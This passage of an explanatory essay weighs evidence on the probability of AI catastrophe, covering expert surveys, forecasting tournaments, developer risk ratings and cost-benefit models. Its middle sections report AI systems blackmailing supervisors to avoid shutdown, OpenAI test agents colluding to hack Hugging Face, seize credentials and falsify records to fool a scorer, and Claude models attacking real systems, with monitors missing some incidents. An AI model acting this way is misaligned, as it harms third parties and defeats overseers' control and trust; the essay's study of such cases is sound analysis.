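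This makes it very unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the result. But the checks are weaker evidence about people who never opened the survey, some of whom may think such forecasts are worthless. The whole field could also be biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a survey of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such people might expect powerful AI sooner, which would tend to raise their risk estimates, or they might trust their colleagues to make it safe, which would tend to lower them.

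A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Its organisers asked attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders and thinkers in that field, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all of them from 5% to 95%.

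These are overall estimates too, and the question doesn't specify AI. One respondent was thinking partly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it. The organisers warned that people who work on existential risk have usually already decided that it is serious. A critic added that the guests came mainly from one cluster of opinion within AI safety, which he guessed made up about 30% of the field's thinking. The median is close to the 30% in Bensinger's 2021 survey, but both groups are largely people who chose to work on the problem.

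Interviews are even more selective. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the non-profit Palisade Research published twelve interviews with current and former staff of large AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10%. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that those who agreed to be interviewed were mainly people who had something to say.

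### Familiarity and concern

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether people who know more about AI safety are more worried. If they are, a survey of AI researchers in general might understate the risk. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but he also wrote to about 100 PhD students and to safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

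Field asked people how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. These answers measure agreement, so they can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, either overall or without safety work. He also asked how well people knew various technical terms, and some 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool, tend to think anyone can switch off a badly behaved system, and consider the risks overstated. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety concepts. When he asked whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

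Field thinks that explaining the basic concepts would help people discuss the danger. But the link between knowing these concepts and being worried doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worried. Worried people may read more about it, and those who find the subject unconvincing may stop reading early. Safety researchers also know the terms because of their jobs. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else, so familiarity probably has at most a modest effect on the average researcher's estimate.

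Responses to two statements in Field's survey illustrate the difference between a high risk and a nonzero one. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They could consistently think that the risk deserves attention but is lower than people often claim.

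### Questions that change the amount of safety work

Apart from the 2021 survey that asked about a world without further work by longtermists, hardly any surveys have asked for anything close to an estimate of the risk without safety work. The organisers of an event at Harvard came close when they adapted AI Impacts' main question and added "unimpeded" in brackets. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%.

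These figures are far above the AI researchers' 5% and 16.2% in 2023, but the added word "unimpeded" may explain little of the difference. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, answered more than two years later, and picked from bands instead of writing a number. "Unimpeded" is also ambiguous. It could mean a world with no regulation but plenty of alignment research, or one where nobody does anything to reduce the risk.

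A better method is to ask the same people about two levels of effort. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with 272 experts, covering 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. They gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if things carried on as usual. With what the researchers call pragmatic mitigations, they still put the chance above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

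A "catastrophe" in that study could be a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so its figures aren't comparable with estimates of extinction. Its first condition also resembles a world with today's level of safety work rather than none. But researchers could use the same design to measure the preventable risk of permanent loss of control.

### The forecasting tournaments

Surveys give respondents little reason to think hard or consider opposing arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other subjects. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and read other teams' arguments. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

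The superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. These overall estimates include misuse, but neither question covers a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

Opinions within the groups differed even more. Seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from at most one in a million to 37%.

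Months of discussion did little to bring the two sides together, perhaps because the tournament covered many dangers and participants hadn't spent long enough on AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller study in 2023 and published it in 2024. It recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks reading about the subject and debating it.

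The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would never recover. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. They apparently agreed fairly well about the next few years but disagreed about what would follow from them.

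The two groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that time. So the sceptics also saw a substantial long-term risk, but they expected slower change and doubted that it would end in extinction this century. Some of the agreement may come from the fact that these outcomes are much broader than catastrophe.

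### Checking the shorter-term forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the 2022 tournament also included questions about nearer-term AI progress, which both groups underestimated. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

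The experts did better, having given the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had. That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk to the extent that it depended on expecting slow progress. But one surprise about mathematics is weak evidence about whether advanced AI will have safe aims. The institute found no clear connection between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk.

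### Mean, median and geometric mean

When answers are this far apart, the result depends heavily on the choice of average. The table shows three averages of invented answers from five people, and how each average changes when one person changes their answer.

| The five answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 19.2% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, **99%** | 25.0% | 5% | 4.0% |
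| **0.0001%**, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 19.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| **0%**, 1%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 19.2% | 5% | 0% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried person and hardly at all on the least worried, while the geometric mean does the opposite. The median depends only on the person in the middle.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey shows the same pattern. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the main question ran from 0% to 70%. The high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%, while the median was 5%. Because the range starts at 0%, at least one researcher in twenty gave that answer, which makes the geometric mean of the whole sample zero. An analyst can avoid this by replacing the zeros with a small number, but the result then depends on the number chosen.

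The median is the better measure of what a typical researcher thinks. If you think each respondent is equally likely to have the right view of AI, the mean is your own estimate, by the law of total probability. But few readers would trust every respondent equally, and a reader who gives less weight to the most extreme answers will end up below the mean.

The averages for AI researchers in general are all well below 50%, and so is the AI safety leaders' mean of 34%, although about 15% of those leaders gave 70% or more. Surveys of both groups are therefore evidence against the claim that experts agree catastrophe is more likely than not. They don't refute the view that it is, since the majority could be wrong.

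### Asking language models

More answers make an average more reliable only if the answers are at least partly independent. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' main question, five times at each reasoning setting. The models' median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

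These answers shouldn't be counted as the views of 241 more experts, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, including earlier surveys of AI researchers, and developers then adjusted how they respond to sensitive questions. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the human writing overstates the danger, all the models may overstate it too, and averaging their answers won't remove the error. Kauk accepts that the answers aren't independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

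More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that more capable models' estimates might reflect information about their own abilities, but he doesn't claim to have shown this, and price is only a rough guide to capability.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2024 that probability estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say forecasters can rely only on personal judgement, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They regard the resulting figures as guesses that look more scientific than they are.

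A forecaster's good record doesn't solve this problem, they argue, because it comes from ordinary questions and reveals little about skill with very unlikely events. The usual way of scoring forecasts shows why. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the average extra penalty for the error is

(q − p)².

Forecasting 70% when the true probability is 60% adds an average of 0.01 to a forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is one in a million adds only about 0.0001, although the estimate is 10,000 times too high. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every tiny risk and still have an excellent score. Someone who habitually said 0.01% when the true probability was 1% would receive a similarly small penalty.

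Narayanan and Kapoor also think that governments need to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, and can't do so with a guess that many informed people reject. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

AI Impacts responds to the general objection that experts have no valid basis for such predictions, without naming Narayanan and Kapoor. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough and that the best response is often to study the problem urgently. But the surveys disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, however unreliable each answer may be. She adds that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to rush a technology depends on a view of its dangers just as much as a decision to regulate it does, even if nobody writes the probability down.

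The surveys can't justify a policy that would be sensible if the risk were 10% but foolish if it were 5%, because rewording a question can change the estimate by that much. But they do give a reason not to assume that the risk is negligible, as a government might otherwise do without noticing.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would be somewhat weaker if researchers could measure parts of the risk, such as how often a given kind of training produces a system that deceives its developers.

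## What the behaviour of real AI systems adds

Researchers can't measure the probability of a catastrophe directly, but they can measure how AI systems behave today. They have answered three questions this way, and each answer is relevant to a different claim about the risk. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Question | Example of a result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Can systems misbehave in this way? | A system blackmails someone in a test | Whether the risk is above zero |
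| How often do they misbehave? | It does so in 30% of tests | How high the risk is |
| How much does a safety measure help? | Extra training cuts the 30% to 5% | How much risk is preventable |

Different claims about AI risk need different evidence. A single case of blackmail by an AI system, however alarming, doesn't establish how often such behaviour occurs. Even a high rate wouldn't show whether better training would fix the problem.

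### Whether a misbehaviour can happen

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found many examples of "specification gaming", where a system meets its goal as literally specified but not as its designers intended. In one, OpenAI rewarded a system for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to keep circling and crashing instead of finishing the race. But Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

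Clearer examples followed in 2025, when Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in simulated situations where a harmful act would help the model achieve its goal. According to a summary in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to blackmail or helped with corporate espionage. In another simulation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down, which is an instance of what instrumental convergence predicts.

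The experiments show that such behaviour is possible. One company's mistake can't be the whole explanation, because models from every major developer tested showed some of it. But the testers designed the situations so that the models had something to gain by causing harm, so the results don't show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

### How far one finding should move an estimate

Suppose a reader has 20% credence that the risk is high, meaning that catastrophe is more likely than not without safety work. If the risk is high, she thinks experiments like Anthropic's have a 90% chance of finding some blackmail. If the risk is low, she still puts the chance at 70%, because the testers are looking hard for bad behaviour and a model could pick up blackmail from the stories it learned from. Once she hears that they found some, her credence that the risk is high should be

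(0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.18 ÷ 0.74 = 0.243,

or about 24%. She has learned something, but not much, because she expected the finding either way.

If the experiments had found no blackmail, her credence would have fallen to about 8%, because she thinks that result is three times as likely if the risk is low as if it is high. The absence of misbehaviour has to count as evidence of safety if its presence counts as evidence of danger. The strength of that evidence depends on the systems tested. Some researchers Hadshar interviewed thought the systems of 2023 weren't capable enough, or didn't pursue goals consistently enough, to seek power, even if later ones would. On that view, finding no power-seeking in 2023 was only weak evidence of safety.

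Five findings of the same strength would raise the reader's credence from 20% to about 47% if they were independent, but experiments on similar models trained in similar ways are not independent. If the blackmail comes from stories in the training text, a second experiment will probably produce it for the same reason.

A finding that is much less likely if the risk is low would change her credence more. For example, researchers might discover that ordinary training gives systems aims that outlast their tasks, and that attempts to remove those aims fail. If she thinks this discovery has a 60% chance when the risk is high and a 10% chance when it is low, it would raise her credence that the risk is high to 60%.

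### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. Although the agents were taking a test, nobody had staged the attack, so an artificial scenario can't explain the behaviour.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes findings from about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. Wijk and Cotra are on the staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research.

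OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises, an estimated 30–40% of which were impossible to complete in the permitted way. It intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the exercises, and could have passed by submitting those answers. But they wrongly believed that the program scoring them would check how they got their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it.

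The investigators used an AI model to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting in detail.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computing resources or login details | 66 |
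| Helping other agents | 21 |

The incident shows that an agent can try to gain access to other people's computers even when its goal is only to pass a test. About two-thirds of the sampled agents sought resources or login details useful for many purposes, much as Bostrom's list of intermediate goals would predict. The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

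There is much less evidence of any aim beyond the test. Some agents falsified records of their own actions, but their written reasoning was about deceiving the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This mostly fits Shah's prediction, published a month earlier, that training on short tasks would produce systems that cheat for a good score. The prediction fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some circumstances, which might explain this, but nobody has established that it does.

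A worried reader can reply that a narrow aim might be enough for a catastrophe if far more capable agents could get a better score by taking control of the company that tests them. A sceptic can point out that most of the agents stopped running on the fifth day and Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. The evidence so far can't settle this, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out the questions that matter most for estimating the probability of catastrophe: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour.

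### How often systems misbehave

In similar but smaller incidents at Anthropic, four Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic reports two very different frequencies in its assessment of the incidents.

The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four, which makes the rate about one per 120 million transcripts. In the company's simulated copy of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

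The two figures are compatible because nearly all of the 481 million transcripts came from situations where the model had little opportunity to do this sort of harm. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(the situation arises) × P(harm | the situation arises).

The 80% estimates the second factor for one model in one kind of situation. The first factor depends on how people use AI systems, and it could rise quickly as companies give agents more freedom. Both figures are needed, because the 80% alone makes these models sound constantly dangerous, and one in 120 million doesn't show what would happen if such situations became common.

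Measured rates could eventually supply the weights that the counting argument lacks, but they will have to cover more than one kind of behaviour. In the same simulation, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this number too, because the models took those actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

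Anthropic describes the models' faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Recklessness could still be catastrophic in a powerful enough system, but these findings give little support to an estimate that assumes AI systems will secretly plan for years.

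The assessment also shows how hard it is to discover a model's aims. Anthropic first said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as the models had written in their reasoning. It then reran Claude Mythos 5 from points within the transcript, varying the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence hardly affected the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack wasn't allowed.

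A model's own explanation is therefore weak evidence of why it acted. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on such explanations when studying the Hugging Face agents. They also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They warn that its summaries may be too charitable.

### How much a safety measure helps

To measure the effect of a safety measure, researchers compare the same system with and without it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, did this for ten faults, including deception, power-seeking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods and try them out on small language models. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The score for a method was

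(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before),

so 0 means no improvement and 1 means that the fault has gone, as far as the test can detect.

As a hypothetical example, a method that scores 0.85 would take a model from being honest in 60% of tests to being honest in 94%. According to Anthropic, the best automated method for reducing deception closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the best human proposal. The comparison was uneven because the automated researchers could revise their methods for up to two days, while the 28 humans couldn't try theirs out. The automated method was also the best of roughly 150, and picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good it is.

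Chen and colleagues checked whether the models had just learned to pass particular tests. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the automated researchers never saw, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against only one test did not improve results on others. Someone who reads that a safety measure "works" should therefore ask whether it works on tests its designers weren't aiming at.

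These results are good evidence that some safety work changes behaviour, but an 85% reduction in measured deception needn't reduce the probability of catastrophe by 85%. Suppose someone estimates a 40% probability of catastrophe without safety work, and 20 of those percentage points come from faults that tests like these can detect. Removing 85% of that part lowers the risk by 17 points. If only 4 points come from detectable faults, the same training lowers it by 3.4. Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can measure, and left out problems where people can't reliably judge whether an answer is right. Those problems could account for much of the danger from systems that know more than their makers do.

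Anthropic's fall from 80% to 30% is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular measure, because Claude Mythos 5 and the newer models differ in many ways. In a more direct comparison, the company found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Another type, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the worst incident. Anthropic traced this to the same biased reasoning that had affected the model, which makes it a small, real example of two safeguards failing together.

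### The missing case without safety work

Every major AI system that the public uses has had some safety work. Its developers have trained it to refuse certain requests, tested it and usually added monitoring. So none of these systems directly shows how AI would behave without safety work.

Good behaviour from an AI system with safety training and monitoring doesn't show how it would behave without them, just as normal blood pressure in a patient taking blood-pressure tablets doesn't show whether the patient needs them. Bad behaviour is more informative. If a system causes harm in 30% of tests despite its safety training, it would probably do so at least as often without that training, unless the training had backfired.

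Researchers have several partial substitutes for the missing case. One is a model that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had safety training. It is also bad at following instructions, so no company would put it in charge of anything important. Developers sometimes make "helpful-only" models too, which follow instructions but don't refuse harmful ones. These are closer to what a company might sell if it cared only about usefulness. But training a model to follow instructions is itself alignment work, so even these models don't represent a world with no alignment work.

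Some tests remove a single safeguard. For example, the models in the Anthropic incidents ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic says the filters on another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. That indicates how much one safeguard matters, but the models still had all their other training.

Researchers also build "model organisms", AI systems that they deliberately train to have a dangerous trait. Experiments on these systems can show whether a monitor would catch one, but not how often ordinary training would produce one, just as infecting mice in a laboratory doesn't reveal how common a disease is.

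A better experiment would train two copies of a capable agent in the same way, except that one gets no safety training, and compare them in a securely isolated environment. It would measure the effect of removing safety work, as the "do" in the no-safety-work formula requires, but only the part of that work done in training. It couldn't show what companies would do without regulators or security teams, or how often people would give real power to a system without safety training. Researchers should also run it only if the copy without safety training is far too weak to cause a catastrophe.

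### From current systems to far more capable ones

All this evidence comes from systems that couldn't take over the world if they tried. To use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe, one has to judge how behaviour will change as systems become more capable.

Hadshar describes two early studies that give some reason for concern. In one, larger language models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to express a wish to gain power and avoid shutdown. In the other, agents were given slightly wrong goals, and the more capable agents strayed further from what the researchers intended. Some of the changes were sudden, so tests on a slightly weaker system might have given no warning.

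Anthropic found that biased reasoning has generally become less common across its released models since the Claude 4 series, even as they became more capable. This shows that misbehaviour needn't get worse with every generation while people are working to reduce it. The newer models also had better alignment training, so the finding doesn't show that greater capability alone makes systems safer.

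Shah and Yudkowsky could both find support in the 2026 incidents. Weaker systems failed first, people noticed, and developers improved their monitoring, as Shah expects. But Anthropic's tests before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, and the company says that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive problems will appear only later, and no test on today's models can rule that out. This is a reason to doubt very low estimates, but it also means that the incidents don't confirm his very high ones.

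The size of the extrapolation also matters. A method that still works on a model 4.7 times larger will probably work on one slightly larger than that, but it is much less safe to assume that it will work on a system that understands its own training better than the people running that training do.

### Developers' own risk ratings

Anthropic regularly rates the risk from its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first of these ratings in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They rated the risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as still very low but higher than before. In July,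 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated a "very low" rating for Claude Fable 5.

In August, Anthropic raised its broad rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These ratings have no numbers attached, so nobody can use the change to update a probability. It could mean a rise from 0.1% to 1%, or from 1% to 3%.

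The ratings apply to particular models with Anthropic's safeguards in place, so they are not estimates of what would happen without safety work or of the danger from more powerful systems in ten years' time. Hubinger, an internal reviewer of the pilot report, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. That estimate is consistent with a very low rating for the models of 2025.

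A company has an interest in rating its own products as safe, although METR independently reviewed the pilot report and Anthropic has now raised its risk rating. A rating also can't reflect problems that the company hasn't noticed. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't find it until August, six months after it had rated that model's risk as very low.

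Low ratings also depend on the models being unable to hide dangerous behaviour. In its April report, Anthropic said it didn't believe Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. Suppose a tester starts with a 10% probability that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests would catch such a model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If the model deceives well enough that they would catch it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 8%.

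## How the size of the risk changes what to do

Lowering an estimate from 8% to 1% matters only if somebody would act differently at 1%. The usual rule for such decisions is to take a precaution if

reduction in the probability of the loss × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

For example, a £100 lock that lowers the chance of a £20,000 burglary from 3% to 2% is worth buying, because it reduces the expected loss by 0.01 × £20,000 = £200.

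Applying the rule to human lives requires a dollar value per life, and American government agencies use about $10 million. They get such figures from the choices people make about small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them would together receive $10 million for one expected death. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. The table assumes that a programme of safety work removes a tenth of the risk that would exist without it.

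| Risk without the programme | Reduction | Worth spending up to |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | One in 10 billion | $330,000 |
| One in a million | One in 10 million | $330 million |
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | $3.3 trillion |
| 10% | 1 percentage point | $33 trillion |
| 50% | 5 percentage points | $165 trillion |

The risk is above zero in every row, so someone who knows only that it's above zero can't tell whether to spend $330,000 or several trillion dollars.

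The last two rows shouldn't be taken literally. The United States produces about $28 trillion a year, so it couldn't spend $165 trillion. The $10 million figure is also based on small risks, and people who are already giving up much of their income will pay less for each further bit of safety.

The value of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose the best available work would lower the probability of one danger from 60% to 59.9%, and similar work would lower the probability of another from 3% to 1%. If the losses are equal, the work on the second is worth 20 times as much. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain because alignment is impossible has no reason to fund alignment research, though they might have a strong reason to stop people from building the AI systems.

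The reduction in risk also has to come from the spending being considered. Christiano's figures imply a reduction of 35 percentage points from all the effort he expects, but an extra billion dollars might reduce the risk by far less, or by almost nothing if researchers have already done the most useful work.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this rule to the American government, counting only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They combine these into a risk of about 1.85% per decade. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

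They propose a decade of precautions, including vaccine research, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save an average of 181,500 American lives. With the lowest official value of $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Cost-benefit analysis gives less weight to benefits that arrive later, so they discount this by 7% a year for ten years:

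$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The benefit of the precautions exceeds their cost, and about 80% of that benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the calculation. To support it, they imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours and claim that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. This illustrates the assumption but provides no evidence for it.

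AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget. On the same cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so the work would break even by removing about 0.15% of the risk from AI. But if that risk were one in a million per decade, removing all of it would be worth less than $650 million, and the $10 billion would be a poor use of public money.

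Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave people who might live in the distant future out of their argument. If governments treated the loss of those lives as overwhelmingly important, they could justify enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, such as cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for underground colonies that could rebuild civilisation. Voters wouldn't accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it is based largely on what people are willing to pay for their own safety.

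### How much to spend on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He admits that the comparison is limited and that 4% may not have been the right amount. But if people will give up that much to deal with a 0.3% risk of death, a 1% risk from AI could also justify spending a lot.

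According to Gilson (2026), the two worst cases that concern Jones are an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands and a superintelligent AI that wipes people out. Jones's figures therefore cover misuse as well as misaligned AI.

In his model, the risk after spending an amount x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety work, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α is how quickly spending removes it. The preventable risk is therefore φδ₀. Society should keep spending until the next dollar would do more good if spent on ordinary consumption.

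Jones's baseline is a 1% risk over ten years. He assumes that half of this risk is preventable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the preventable part. The table shows how the best level of spending changes when he varies these assumptions.

| Assumptions | Preventable risk | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 points | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 1 point | 23.2% |
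| Risk of 0.5% | 0.25 points | 8.3% |
| Risk of 1%, only a fifth preventable | 0.2 points | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the preventable risk | 0.5 points | 7.2% |

A 1% risk that is mostly unpreventable justifies less spending than a 0.5% risk that is half preventable. In the formula for the best level of spending, φ and δ₀ appear only as a product, so the level of risk matters only through the preventable part. A 10% risk of which only 2% is preventable would justify the same spending as in the fourth row.

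Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. When he allowed a risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These calculations don't count benefits to future generations. The averages are only a rough guide for a government, because it has to choose one budget without knowing which run resembles the real world.

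In a third of the original runs, the best amount to spend was nothing. The same is true if the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. These results seem to contradict the simple rule that even a one-in-a-million risk justifies some spending, but they follow from Jones's curve, which implies that the first $10 billion would remove only about 0.025% of the preventable risk. If a few good research projects could do much better than that, some spending would make sense even at a baseline risk of 0.1%.

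### Pascal's mugging

Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a thousand lives in return. You refuse, so he offers to save a trillion lives, then a trillion trillion. By Cromwell's rule, the probability you assign to his telling the truth should never be exactly zero. If that probability doesn't fall as fast as his promises grow, he will eventually name a number large enough for the expected benefit to exceed the value of your wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Most people are sure they shouldn't pay, but philosophers don't agree on where the reasoning goes wrong.

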